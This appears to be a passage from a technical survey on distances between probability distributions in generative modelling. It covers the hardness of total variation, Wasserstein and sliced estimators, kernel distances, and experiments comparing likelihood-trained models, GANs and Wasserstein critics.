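| KL(P‖Q) | Samples from P, density of Q | n density evaluations | 1/√n for a fixed Q, plus an unknown constant | Usable if Q has a density that covers the data |
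| W1 | Samples | About n³ log n | n^(−1/d) for d above 2 | Usable almost everywhere |
| Neural distance | Samples | n network evaluations per discriminator update | 1/√n times a factor for the network's size | Depends on the discriminator |
| MMD | Samples | About n² kernel evaluations | 1/√n | Usable, but tiny if the kernel is too narrow |

### Why total variation is hard

TV is easy to estimate when both densities can be computed. It equals the average of max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x)) over draws x from P, and 10,000 draws give this average to within about 0.01. This doesn't work for a generative model, because nobody knows p, and a GAN doesn't give a way to compute q either.

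TV is hard to compute exactly even with a complete description of both distributions. A distribution over d independent bits takes only d numbers to describe but has 2^d outcomes. The KL between two such distributions is the sum of the KLs for each bit, so it takes d short calculations, but TV is not a sum of this kind. *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing TV exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

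Their proof starts from the problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers multiply to a given target. Let bit i be 1 with probability a_i/(1 + a_i), where a_i is the ith number. The probability of a string is proportional to the product of the numbers whose bits are 1, so the task is to count the strings with probability exactly v, the value corresponding to the target. For a suitable second distribution, the TV is the sum of max(0, P(x) − v) over all strings. As v passes the probability of some string, the slope of this sum changes by the number of strings with that probability. Two TV values for slightly different distributions are enough to compute this change.

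Approximating TV is often easier than computing it exactly. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives a fast randomized method for independent coordinates that estimates TV to within a chosen percentage, however small the TV is. Plain averaging over draws can't do this because it can't distinguish a TV of 2^(−d) from zero. Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* that even this kind of approximation is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, which describe each variable by its dependence on a few others.

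Algorithms now exist for several richer families of distributions. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, September 2026) gives one for mixtures of independent-coordinate distributions. It runs in time polynomial in the number of components, whereas earlier methods took exponential time. The algorithm reads the coordinates one at a time and keeps a short weighted list of partial strings, chosen so that the sum of absolute values stays nearly the same for every linear combination of the components. Later coordinates can only produce such combinations, so the list remains valid whatever their values. The method extends to a class of probabilistic circuits, which build distributions from sums and products, and the proof has been verified in Lean, a proof checker.

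A month later, *Deterministic Approximation of the Total Variation Distance Between Spin Systems* (Li and Yang, 2026) gave an algorithm that uses no randomness. It covers physics models in which each site of a network interacts with a limited number of neighbours, provided that the interactions are weak enough or an external field is strong enough. However, *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems* (Feng, Liu and Yang, 2025) proved that the problem becomes hard again when only some of the sites are compared, even if both full models are easy to sample from. A model with hidden variables is in this position because its output is only part of what it generates.

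A trained generator has even less structure. In complexity theory, it is a circuit that turns random bits into a sample. The Statistical Difference problem is to decide whether the TV between the outputs of two such circuits is at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. Sahai and Vadhan (2003) proved in *A Complete Problem for Statistical Zero Knowledge* that this problem is complete for the class SZK, so an efficient solution would give efficient solutions to every problem in the class. SZK contains the problems for which a powerful prover can convince a verifier that the answer is yes while revealing essentially nothing else.

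The proof system for Statistical Difference is a guessing game. The verifier secretly picks one of the two circuits, runs it and shows the prover the output, and the prover guesses which circuit produced it. The best guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is at least 5/6 if the distributions are far apart and at most 2/3 if they are close. A preliminary step called polarisation pushes the TV towards 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. When the distributions are far apart, the prover then almost always names the circuit the verifier picked, so the verifier learns nothing new.

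Switching to JS doesn't help, because the same problem for JS is also SZK-complete, even when the gap between "far" and "close" shrinks polynomially (*Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime*, Berman, Degwekar and colleagues, 2019). For TV, the known proof of completeness requires the square of the upper threshold to exceed the lower one. Thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 satisfy this (4/9 > 1/3), but 0.6 and 0.4 do not (0.36 < 0.4).

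These theorems concern the worst-case pair of circuits, and a particular trained generator may be much easier to compare. W1 is just as hard to compute between circuits as TV if any two different outputs count as distance 1 apart, because the two distances are then equal. W1 seems easier in practice because developers settle for computing it between two samples.

### Exact transport and entropic smoothing

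For two samples of n points each, at least one optimal plan pairs the points one to one, so computing W1 means finding which of the n! pairings has the smallest total distance. Standard algorithms do this without trying them all, and *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures* (2026) gives their running time as order n³ log n. Ignoring constants, that is about a million operations for a batch of 64 and 10^13 for 10,000 points.

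Exact transport is therefore affordable on small batches, and some models train on it without any critic. Lu, Zhong and Wong (2025), in *Efficient Generative Modeling via Penalized Optimal Transport Network*, minimise

W1(P, Q) + Σ λ_j · W1(P_j, Q_j),

where P_j and Q_j are the distributions of coordinate j alone and the λ_j are weights. Looking at one coordinate cannot increase W1, so this loss lies between W1 and (1 + Σ λ_j) · W1. It controls W1 with no loss. The joint term still has a sampling error of order n^(−1/d), but the one-dimensional terms converge at 1/√n, which is useful for tables of data where researchers care about individual columns.

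Entropic smoothing makes larger samples affordable. It adds to the transport cost a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the plan and one that pairs points at random. The best plan then gives the pair x_i, y_j a weight of

a_i · e^(−|x_i − y_j|/λ) · b_j

for some positive numbers a_i and b_j. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows and columns of the matrix of exponentials in turn, until each adds up to 1/n. One pass takes about n² operations, and a smaller λ needs more passes.

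The average distance travelled under this plan is at least W1, because W1 is the minimum over all plans, and at most W1 + λ log n. A small average distance therefore still guarantees a small W1 between the samples. For 10,000 points, a λ of about 0.001 keeps the excess below 0.01.

A larger λ speeds up the computation but distorts the target. If P and Q both put half their mass on 0 and half on 1, W1 is zero, but the smoothed plan with λ = 1 moves some mass between the two points, and the average distance moved is 0.27. When λ is very large, the plan pairs points at random, and the generator that minimizes the average distance always outputs one central point. A common correction subtracts half the average distance obtained by matching each distribution to itself. With this correction, a very large λ gives half the squared energy distance, a kernel distance that controls W1 much more weakly.

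### Projections onto lines

In one dimension, the optimal plan pairs the smallest point with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, so computing W1 only requires sorting. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) defines the sliced Wasserstein distance by projecting both distributions onto a line, computing the one-dimensional distance and averaging over all directions. In practice, a program averages over a random selection of directions. For each direction, projecting n points in d dimensions takes order nd operations, and sorting them takes order n log n. The max-sliced distance instead uses the direction with the largest distance, which the program has to search for.

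Sliced W1 and max-sliced W1 can't exceed W1, because projecting points onto a line never moves them further apart. Both lose little when P and Q differ in a simple way. If Q is P shifted by a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, W1 and max-sliced W1 are both 1, and sliced W1 is about √(2/(πd)). That is only 0.007 for 64 by 64 colour images, but the ratio of sliced W1 to W1 is the same for every size of shift.

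The worst case is much less favourable. On a ball of fixed radius, the best general bounds are

W1 ≤ C · (sliced W1)^(1/d) for d of at least 3, and W1 ≤ C · (max-sliced W1)^(2/(d+2)).

In 2025, Guillaume Carlier and colleagues proved the bound on W1 in terms of the sliced distance and showed that its exponent is optimal. *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (Niles-Weed and Shkrob, 2026) shows the same for the max-sliced exponent, which Bobkov and Götze had obtained earlier. In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, guaranteeing a W1 of at most 0.1 takes a sliced distance of 10^(−10) or a max-sliced distance of 10^(−6).

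Niles-Weed and Shkrob build their counterexample from wide, thin discs. Inside each disc, P and Q arrange their mass differently across the thickness. Projecting onto a line nearly perpendicular to the disc preserves this difference, but projecting onto any other line blurs it over the disc's width. One such disc is enough to make the average distance between the projections very small. To make the maximum distance small too, they scatter many discs with different orientations, so that projecting onto any line preserves the difference in only a few of them.

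Niles-Weed and Shkrob prove a better bound for the case where one distribution sits on N points and the optimal plan sends all mass to the nearest of them. W1 is then at most C√d · K times the sliced distance, where K depends on how the points are spread and never exceeds N. The empirical distribution P_n is of this kind, but with 50,000 training images K could be as large as 50,000, and the linear dependence on K cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

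### Gaussian smoothing and kernel distances

Adding Gaussian noise of width σ to both distributions cannot increase W1, because a plan can add the same noise to both members of each pair. It also cannot hide much. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that noise moves a distribution by at most σ√d in W1, so

W1(P, Q) ≤ W1(P_σ, Q_σ) + 2σ√d.

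For 64 by 64 colour images and a noise width of 0.1, the extra term is about 22, and the image space is 111 across. Smoothing reduces the sampling error to order 1/√n but doesn't reduce the computation, since a program still has to solve a transport problem between noisy samples.

Kernel distances save both. The energy distance is an example of MMD, and its square is

E(P, Q)² = 2 E|x − y| − E|x − x′| − E|y − y′|,

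where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. A program only has to average distances between pairs of samples. Bottou, Arjovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling*, prove that E² is at most 2 · W1. They also show that if P_n replaces P, the expected value of E² rises by exactly E|x − x′|/n, where x and x′ are again draws from P.

This increase is the same for every generator chosen independently of the sample, so the sampled energy distance ranks such generators correctly on average. The sampled W1 does not. In the earlier Gaussian example, it preferred a generator that always outputs the mean to a perfect one. With 10,000 training examples in very many dimensions, their energy distances from the sample are about 0.77 and 0.01, so the perfect generator comes out far ahead. (A copy of the training set still scores zero.)

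The small sampling error also shows how weakly the energy distance E controls W1. A sample of n points from P is within order 1/√n of P in energy distance, but if P has a density, the sample is at least order n^(−1/d) away in W1. So if W1 is always at most a constant times E^a, a can't exceed 2/d. In ten dimensions, guaranteeing a W1 of 0.1 would therefore require an energy distance of 0.00001 or less, ignoring constants. The same limit applies to any distance with a sampling error of order 1/√n in every dimension, so a distance this easy to estimate from samples can't control W1 well in general.

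The choice of kernel affects the gradient. If P and Q are single points θ apart, the squared energy distance is 2θ, which has a slope of 2 at any separation. With a Gaussian kernel of width h, the squared MMD is 2 − 2e^(−θ²/(2h²)). At a separation of 10h, its slope is about 4 × 10^(−21)/h, so gradient descent would hardly move the generator.

### Network critics

A Wasserstein GAN trains a critic network instead of solving the transport problem, and each update takes n network evaluations. If the critic is K-Lipschitz, its gap is at most K · W1, but a small gap does not always mean a small W1, as pseudorandom generators show.

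With clipped weights, K can vary by a factor of thousands. In a network with five layers of 128 units and weights clipped to between −0.01 and 0.01, each layer can stretch distances by a factor of 1.28 if every weight is 0.01, and the five layers together by 3.4. If the signs are random, each layer stretches distances by a factor of at most about 0.23, and the five together by at most 0.0006. Arjovsky and colleagues noted that a small clipping range can make gradients vanish in deep critics, while with a large one the weights may take a long time to reach their limits. They tried alternatives such as projecting the weights onto a sphere, but these made little difference to the results.

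A gradient penalty acts directly on the critic's slope, usually by subtracting λ(|∇f| − 1)² from the critic's objective, averaged over random points on the lines between real and generated samples. The critic can still exceed a slope of 1 if the gain outweighs the penalty. For two parallel segments θ apart and a linear critic, the best slope is 1 + θ/(2λ). With the common choice of λ = 10, the slope is 1.05 at a distance of 1 but 1.5 at a distance of 10, where the critic's gap is 15 instead of 10. Each critic update also takes more computation, because training has to differentiate the critic's gradient.

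The critic's main advantage is that it gives the generator a useful gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for ordinary networks, W1 is continuous in the generator's parameters and differentiable almost everywhere. The best 1-Lipschitz critic gives the exact gradient of W1 wherever the relevant derivatives exist. Training the critic longer therefore makes the generator's updates more reliable, whereas training the discriminator longer under the original GAN loss can make them useless.

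### Why a perfect discriminator gives no signal

A generator learns from the discriminator's slope at each generated point. By the chain rule, the generator's gradient is this slope multiplied by the rate at which the point moves when the generator's parameters change. If the real and generated data lie on separate sets a distance δ apart, a smooth discriminator can output 1 everywhere within δ/3 of the real data and 0 within δ/3 of the generated data. It classifies every example correctly, so no discriminator achieves a better loss, but its slope is zero at every generated point, and so the generator's gradient is zero too.

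Arjovsky and Bottou extend this to surfaces that cross. Two curves in a plane usually meet only at isolated points, which carry no probability. A discriminator can be constant near every other point, so a perfect discriminator still exists and is flat almost everywhere on both curves. The same is true of lower-dimensional surfaces in general unless they line up exactly, which a tiny random shift would prevent.

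Real discriminators are only close to perfect. If a discriminator's value and slope are both within ε of a perfect discriminator's, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its parameters. To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100 percent in fewer than 50 steps. Over 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude.

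Developers of early GANs avoided this by having the generator minimise −log D instead of log(1 − D). Where densities exist and the discriminator is optimal, the gradient of this loss is the gradient of

KL(Q‖P) − 2 JS(P, Q).

This KL hardly penalises a generator for leaving out some of the data, and the JS term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest that this explains why GANs produce convincing images but drop modes. The updates also become erratic when the discriminator is nearly perfect, because the formula divides by D, which is close to zero. If the errors in D and in its slope were independent Gaussian noise, the updates would have infinite variance. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved.

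Adding noise to both real and generated samples removes the flat regions, because the noisy distributions overlap. The discriminator then estimates the JS divergence between them, and if they fit in a ball of diameter C,

W1(P, Q) ≤ 2√V + 2C · √JS(P_σ, Q_σ),

where V is the total variance of the noise. For 64 by 64 colour images and noise of width 0.01 per pixel, the first term is about 2.2. Making the second equally small takes a JS of about 0.0001. Limiting the discriminator's slope is another remedy, and it underlies the guarantee of Kunkel and Trabs for the original loss.

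### Clusters and downhill paths

A loss can have a usable gradient and still lead to a poor solution. Li, Zhang and Farnia (2024), in *On Convergence in Wasserstein Distance and f-divergence Minimization Problems*, study this for data with k equally weighted clusters of identical shape. The model has the right number of clusters and the right shape, so gradient descent only has to find the centres.

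Suppose the target distribution has two clusters a distance L apart, and both of the model's clusters start on the first one. One of the model's clusters has to cross the gap to reach the optimum.

| Position of the moving cluster | JS | TV | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first data cluster | 0.216 | 0.5 | L/2 |
| Halfway across the gap | 0.347 | 0.5 | L/4 |
| On the second data cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 |

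JS must rise before it falls, because half of the model's output lands where there are no data. TV stays constant until the cluster arrives, so its gradient is zero until then. W1 decreases steadily throughout.

Li and colleagues prove that the barrier exists for any number of clusters and for a family of divergences that includes JS, the reverse divergence KL(Q‖P) and the squared Hellinger distance, but not the forward divergence KL(P‖Q). When the data clusters are far enough apart and every model cluster starts on one of them, leaving at least one without a match, the divergence rises somewhere along every continuous path to the optimum, so gradient descent with small steps never reaches it.

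Their positive theorem for W1 assumes at least three dimensions, clusters that each fit in a ball of radius r, and starting centres drawn uniformly from a larger ball that contains all the data centres. If δ is the smallest distance between two data centres, gradient descent finds all of them with probability at least

1 − C · r/δ,

where C depends only on the dimension and the number of clusters. With a fixed learning rate α of at most kr, each model centre ends up within α/k of its target and may oscillate around it. If the rate shrinks to zero slowly enough, the centres converge exactly.

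The proof treats the problem as a matching between model centres and data centres.

1. If the best matching has an average distance more than 4r below that of any other, the optimal transport plan moves each model cluster as a whole to its partner. W1 is then the average distance between partners.
2. The gradient therefore pulls each model centre straight towards its partner with the same strength at any distance, and each step moves it by α/k.
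3. If the best matching leads by more than 6r at the start, it keeps a lead of more than 4r throughout, so no centre changes partner on the way.
4. A random start gives a lead of more than 6r with the probability in the theorem.

The proof gives a very large constant, C = 6 · 2^(2d−1) · √d · (k!)², which is about 4.8 million for five clusters in three dimensions. Guaranteeing a 90 percent success rate would then require clusters about 50 million times smaller than the distance between them. For 64 by 64 colour images, C exceeds 10^7,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. The factor (k!)² comes from summing the failure probabilities over all pairs of matchings and is probably far larger than necessary.

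Li and colleagues tested the predictions by training each GAN for 50 epochs on one cluster and then for 50 on all of them, to see whether the generator would spread to the rest. The first dataset had five Gaussians in the plane, each with standard deviation 0.05. One was centred at the origin and the others at distance 1 from it, in both directions along each axis. GANs based on JS, reverse KL and squared Hellinger distance stayed at the origin. The Wasserstein GAN covered all five clusters, as did a GAN that limits the discriminator's slope and so minimises a hybrid of W1 and JS. The positive theorem requires three dimensions and bounded clusters, so it does not cover this test.

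The image experiments used pairs of clearly different kinds of picture:

- handwritten digits in white on black and in black on white
- 5,000 ships and 5,000 faces
- faces in colour and in greyscale
- churches in colour and in greyscale

A classifier counted how many generated images belonged to the second kind. The JS-based GAN kept producing only the first kind, while the Wasserstein and hybrid GANs produced both. Allowing the hybrid's discriminator to be steeper, which brings the hybrid closer to JS, reduced its share of images of the second kind.

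The Wasserstein GAN covered the modes better than the JS-based GAN but produced lower-quality images. It scored 0.91 for diversity and 0.78 for quality, compared with 0.49 and 1.16 for the JS-based GAN. Some of its images looked like noisy blends of the two kinds. Starting with JS and gradually changing the limit on the discriminator's slope gave 0.84 for diversity and 0.92 for quality.

The two theorems compare the losses from different starting points. The negative one assumes that the model has already settled on some of the clusters, as it had after the first phase of the experiments. For W1, Li and colleagues prove that a downhill path usually exists from such a start too, as long as no three model clusters share a centre, but they don't prove that gradient descent follows it. From a random start with small, bounded clusters, JS would usually fail simply because the model and data clusters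 would not overlap, which would leave JS stuck at log 2 with a gradient of zero.

The positive theorem also depends on a model with enough clusters. A single cluster fitted to two distant ones by minimizing W1 can settle anywhere on the line between them and match neither. The theorem also assumes the exact gradient of W1, whereas a Wasserstein GAN follows the gradient of a critic trained on small batches. Li and colleagues point out that, in simplified models, Wasserstein GANs can circle an optimum without converging to it, even though W1 itself has no such cycles. Lu and colleagues describe mode collapse as a persistent problem for Wasserstein GANs.

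Training a neural generator is harder still, because gradient descent moves its weights and not its cluster centres. *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* originally claimed that, for suitable families of distributions, a path along which the loss never rises connects any starting weights to a global optimum. In an erratum, Bottou and colleagues explain that the path is continuous among distributions but may jump among weights, since very different weights can produce the same distribution. They write that ruling out such jumps is "far from simple". For MMD, *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent in GANs* (2020) gives a condition under which a regularised form of gradient descent reaches the global optimum.

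## Experiments that train on one distance and measure another

Most of the theorems so far give upper bounds, so they don't show how much two distances differ in a trained model. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups tested this by training models on one distance and scoring them on others. They mostly used GANs and invertible networks that are small by current standards. The best of these experiments changed only the training objective, so any difference in the results comes from the objective or from how well it trains.

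### One network trained by likelihood and by a critic

Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, trained the same Real NVP architecture once by maximum likelihood and once as a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping. They used photographs of faces shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A Real NVP is a type of normalising flow, so its density can be computed exactly even after GAN training.

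They scored each version by the average negative log density of held-out faces, in bits per dimension (here, bits per pixel value), where lower is better. A uniform density over all possible images scores 8 bits, because each pixel value has 256 levels. The likelihood version scored 4.27, while the GAN version scored above 8, although its faces looked more coherent. The contrast was clearest for the shallowest network, which learned only locally coherent patches under likelihood training.

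Each face consists of 3,072 numbers, so a difference of at least 3.73 bits per number makes KL(P‖Q) more than 11,000 bits, or at least 7,900 nats, higher for the GAN version. The likelihood version may still be far from P. Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on total variation once KL reaches 2 nats, and in 3,072 dimensions a model reaches that level by scoring just 0.001 bits per dimension above the best possible value.

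All 19,867 validation faces had low densities under the GAN version, so the poor score did not come from a few outliers. The model's own samples averaged −1.12 bits per dimension, which corresponds to a density about 2^28,000 times the uniform density. The network had squeezed its output onto a surface of lower dimension, which Danihelka and colleagues confirmed by examining its derivatives. Computing the density would therefore separate real from generated faces almost perfectly, so the total variation must be close to 1.

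The critic used in training did not remove this error. That fits the theory of Bai and colleagues, whose guarantee for invertible generators requires discriminators that can compute a log density, which ordinary image critics are not designed to do. Training the same generator on the original GAN loss also gave nearly infinite negative log densities, so the problem isn't specific to W1.

Danihelka and colleagues also compared the models in W1 by training a new critic to separate held-out faces from generated ones. They called this critic independent because the generator never received its gradients. Among the likelihood models, the deepest network had the smallest distance. Among the Wasserstein GANs, a shallow and a deep network scored about the same, probably because both trained against the same kind of critic. Both training methods produced generators closer to the training faces than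 to the test faces, so the critic also detected overfitting.

The independent critic measures a neural distance, so a small score gives no upper bound on W1. Danihelka and colleagues used the same architecture and clipping throughout, which keeps the unknown scaling factor roughly constant and makes the scores comparable. But a model that ranks first by this critic may not rank first by the exact W1.

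In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) ran a similar comparison and added a hybrid objective, the Wasserstein GAN loss plus a multiple of the negative log likelihood. They limited the critic's slope with a gradient penalty instead of clipping. They measured sample quality on CIFAR-10 with the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier confidently assigns each generated image to one class and the images cover many classes. For handwritten digits, they used the MODE score, a similar measure.

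| Training objective | Digits, log density (higher is better) | Digits, MODE score | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3,335 | 7.42 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 1,604 | 9.24 | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Hybrid | 3,343 | 9.37 | 4.21 | 3.90 |

On CIFAR-10, each of the two models trained on a single objective did much better than the other on the measure that matched its objective. During Wasserstein training, the critic's loss fell and the samples improved, but the log density of held-out images got steadily worse. The log densities of training and held-out images stayed almost equal, so the GAN was not simply memorising its training set.

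The hybrid model was slightly better than both pure models on digits and fell between them on CIFAR-10, so the two goals are compatible, at least on simple data. Danihelka and colleagues likewise found that a shallow network generated more coherent faces when trained on the GAN loss plus the likelihood than on the likelihood alone, and its log density was not much worse.

These results agree with the ordering of the distances, but they don't show that likelihood training is bad for the exact W1, because neither paper measured it. Coherent samples and a good Inception score are also different goals from a low W1.

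A model can also get a high Inception score by copying its training images. Grover and colleagues built a blurred copy of the training set by placing a Gaussian on every image. With narrow Gaussians, this model produced excellent samples but gave held-out images a low density. Widening the Gaussians raised that density but made the samples worse. At some intermediate widths, the model beat the Wasserstein GAN on both log density and sample quality.

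The comparison depended on exact densities. When Grover and colleagues estimated the densities from generated samples instead, the likelihood model's CIFAR-10 score was 7.82 bits rather than 3.54, and the hybrid appeared to be the best of the three.

### Three GANs scored on each other's criteria

In *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs with Divergences Proposed for Training*, Im, Ma and colleagues (2018) tested whether a GAN does best on the distance it trains on. They compared the original GAN, a Wasserstein GAN and a least-squares GAN, which replaces the logarithms in the loss with squared errors. With a perfect discriminator, the least-squares loss corresponds to another distance built from density ratios, the Pearson χ² divergence.

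For each trained generator, they trained a critic from scratch on each criterion and scored it on held-out images. MMD needed no critic. The bedroom images are from the LSUN dataset. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Data and criterion | Original GAN | Wasserstein GAN | Least-squares GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original GAN | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0030 |
| Digits, Wasserstein | 7.01 | 7.71 | 4.50 |
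| Digits, least squares | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Digits, MMD | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | 8.84 | 9.88 | 7.10 |
| CIFAR-10, least squares | −0.041 | −0.042 | −0.054 |
| CIFAR-10, MMD | 0.054 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Bedrooms, Wasserstein | 3.79 | 2.92 | 3.37 |
| Bedrooms, least squares | −0.146 | −0.206 | −0.173 |
| Bedrooms, MMD | 0.0071 | 0.0058 | 0.0097 |

Im and colleagues concluded that the criteria do not favour the models trained on them. Models won on their own criterion in three of seven comparisons, close to what chance would give with three competitors. The stronger pattern is that, on each dataset, the same model won on every criterion that uses a critic. This was the least-squares GAN on digits and CIFAR-10, and the Wasserstein GAN on bedrooms. On MMD, the Wasserstein GAN won every time.

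The Wasserstein scores are noisy. Over ten training runs on CIFAR-10, their standard deviations were between 2 and 3.4, larger than most of the differences between models. In a significance test, the three GANs differed on the least-squares criterion but not on the Wasserstein criterion. The Wasserstein critic also needed a lot of held-out data. With 300 bedroom images, it agreed with a critic trained on 90,000 only 55 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the least-squares critic.

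A second comparison gives clearer evidence that a Wasserstein GAN can do worse than other GANs on the Wasserstein criterion. Im and colleagues downloaded several GANs that other people had already trained on digits. The Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty scored 0.73 on the Wasserstein criterion, the worst of the five GANs with a score. The best score was 0.46, from DRAGAN, which adds a gradient penalty to the original GAN loss. The standard deviations were only about 0.02, but differences in how the models were trained could also explain the gap.

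On the original criterion, a perfect discriminator reaches V = 2 JS(P, Q) − log 4, and any other discriminator reaches less. A digit score of −0.003 therefore means that JS is at least 0.692, just below its maximum of 0.693. All three generators were almost as far from the data as JS allows, so their JS distances could hardly rank them. None was close to the limit where convergence in a stronger distance would force convergence in a weaker one. A model trained on a weaker distance can therefore score worse on that distance than a model trained on a stronger one without contradicting the ordering theorem.

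The sizes of the networks mattered far more than the loss. In one CIFAR-10 test, a least-squares GAN scored 343 on the Wasserstein criterion (lower is better) with a large generator and a small discriminator, but 13 with a small generator and a large discriminator. The same change took the Wasserstein GAN from 450 to 17. As Zhang and colleagues warned, a small discriminator is easy to fool, and a powerful generator can do so while remaining far from the data.

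Im and colleagues also asked five volunteers which of two sets of 100 generated images looked more realistic. The Wasserstein critic's choice matched theirs on 128 of 131 pairs, the least-squares critic's on 122, the Inception score's on 113 and MMD's on 109. The critic's neural distance matched human judgement well here, though it was too noisy to separate the three GANs reliably.

### How closely a critic approximates the Wasserstein distance

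Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, compared critics with the exact W1 between small batches, which a standard transport algorithm can compute. As well as weight clipping and the gradient penalty, they tested a method called the c-transform. The critic f gives a value to each real image x_j, and each generated image y then receives

g(y) = min over j of (|x_j − y| − f(x_j)).

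This makes f(x_j) + g(y) at most |x_j − y| for every pair. So for any f, the average of f plus the average of g cannot exceed the average distance moved under any transport plan. The method therefore gives a lower bound on the batch W1 without limiting the critic's slope.

Mallasto and colleagues split each dataset in two, trained critics on 500 pairs of batches with 64 images from each part, and tested them on 100 new pairs. The table gives the average errors for a critic with two hidden layers.

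| Data | Weight clipping | Gradient penalty | c-transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 15.0 | 14.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 1.5 |
| Faces | 48.7 | 48.0 | 2.8 |

The errors of the first two methods are about as large as the batch distances themselves, which the c-transform estimated at about 14, 26 and 47 in a related test. These errors may overstate how badly the methods did. If the images were divided at random, both parts follow the same distribution, so the exact W1 between the underlying distributions is zero. A critic trained on old batches then has no lasting difference to learn, and its average gap on new batches should be zero. The c-transform is recomputed for each new batch, so it measures the distance that arises by chance between two random sets of 64 images.

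The results on fixed sets of images fit this explanation. When the critics saw the same 512 images from each part repeatedly, the gradient-penalty estimate rose to 4.2 on digits, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 28 on faces, compared with exact values of 12.7, 24.8 and 43.1. The critics were apparently learning to recognise individual images, but only slowly. On CIFAR-10, the critic had not fully converged after 15,000 steps.

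Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, trained a gradient-penalty critic for much longer, running 300,000 steps with batches of 64 from two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The exact W1 between the sets was 41.21. Dividing the critic's gap by the steepest slope they had observed gave about a tenth of that value. Changing the batch size, learning rate, penalty and architecture didn't fix the underestimate.

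Dividing by the steepest slope means that a single steep spot can lower the whole estimate. But a test on eight Gaussians in the plane, where the sampling error of W1 is small, gave a similar result. At the end of training, the true W1 was 6.9 times the normalised loss. So the critic misses real differences between the distributions as well as chance differences between samples.

Both failures are consistent with the theory of neural distances, since a critic of limited size can miss fine differences. However, a critic that matched W1 on every pair of batches would have the same sampling error as W1.

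### Why better estimates gave worse images

Mallasto and colleagues then trained a face generator with each method for 50,000 generator steps. The c-transform followed the batch W1 much more closely than the gradient penalty did, but its faces were blurry and looked like averages of many people. The gradient penalty gave the best faces, and weight clipping hadn't yet produced anything recognisable. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated this at a higher resolution, with a network based on the StyleGAN architecture, and found the same contrast between the c-transform and the gradient penalty.

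Stanczuk and colleagues also found that the gradient-penalty loss did not fall as the faces improved. This conflicts with Arjovsky and colleagues, who reported that the loss of a Wasserstein GAN tracks image quality, while the JS estimate from an ordinary GAN usually stays constant or rises. Grover and colleagues had also seen the loss fall as the samples improved. Stanczuk and colleagues argue that the loss reflects how well the generator is doing against the current critic, so it can stay the same if the critic improves as fast as the generator.

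The blur has a statistical cause. Marc Bellemare and colleagues had proved in 2017 that minimising W1 on batches can lead to the wrong distribution, even for data with only two values. Suppose 1 percent of the examples are 1 and the rest are 0. If a fraction s of a real batch is 1, and the generator produces a 1 with probability θ, the W1 distance between the batch and the generator's distribution is |s − θ|. The average of this distance over many batches is smallest when θ is the median of s. A batch of 64 contains no 1s about 53 percent of the time, so the median is zero, and the generator that minimises the average never produces a 1.

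Larger batches fix this example but not the general problem. Bellemare and colleagues showed that for every batch size there is a pair of two-valued distributions for which the average batch gradient differs from the true gradient, which has size 1, by at least 0.27. The squared energy distance does not have this bias. For two-valued data, it is 2(s − θ)², and its average over batches is smallest when θ equals the true probability.

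In high dimensions, W1 on batches favours averages, as in the earlier Gaussian example. Stanczuk and colleagues found that for standard Gaussian data in more than 15 dimensions, a generator that always outputs the mean has a lower batch W1 than a perfect one. They then measured the average W1 from random batches of real faces to three other batches:

- one consisting entirely of the average face: 47.91
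- one consisting of cluster centres: 39.44
- one of other real faces: higher than both

A perfect generator of faces would therefore have a worse batch loss than one that repeated a single average face.

The cluster centres come from geometric k-medians, a method that chooses k points to minimise the average distance from each training image to the nearest point. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that no distribution on k points is closer to the training set in W1. If the k points are fixed, the optimal transport plan sends each training image to the nearest one, so W1 is the average distance that k-medians minimises. Each centre looks blurry because it lies near the average of many faces.

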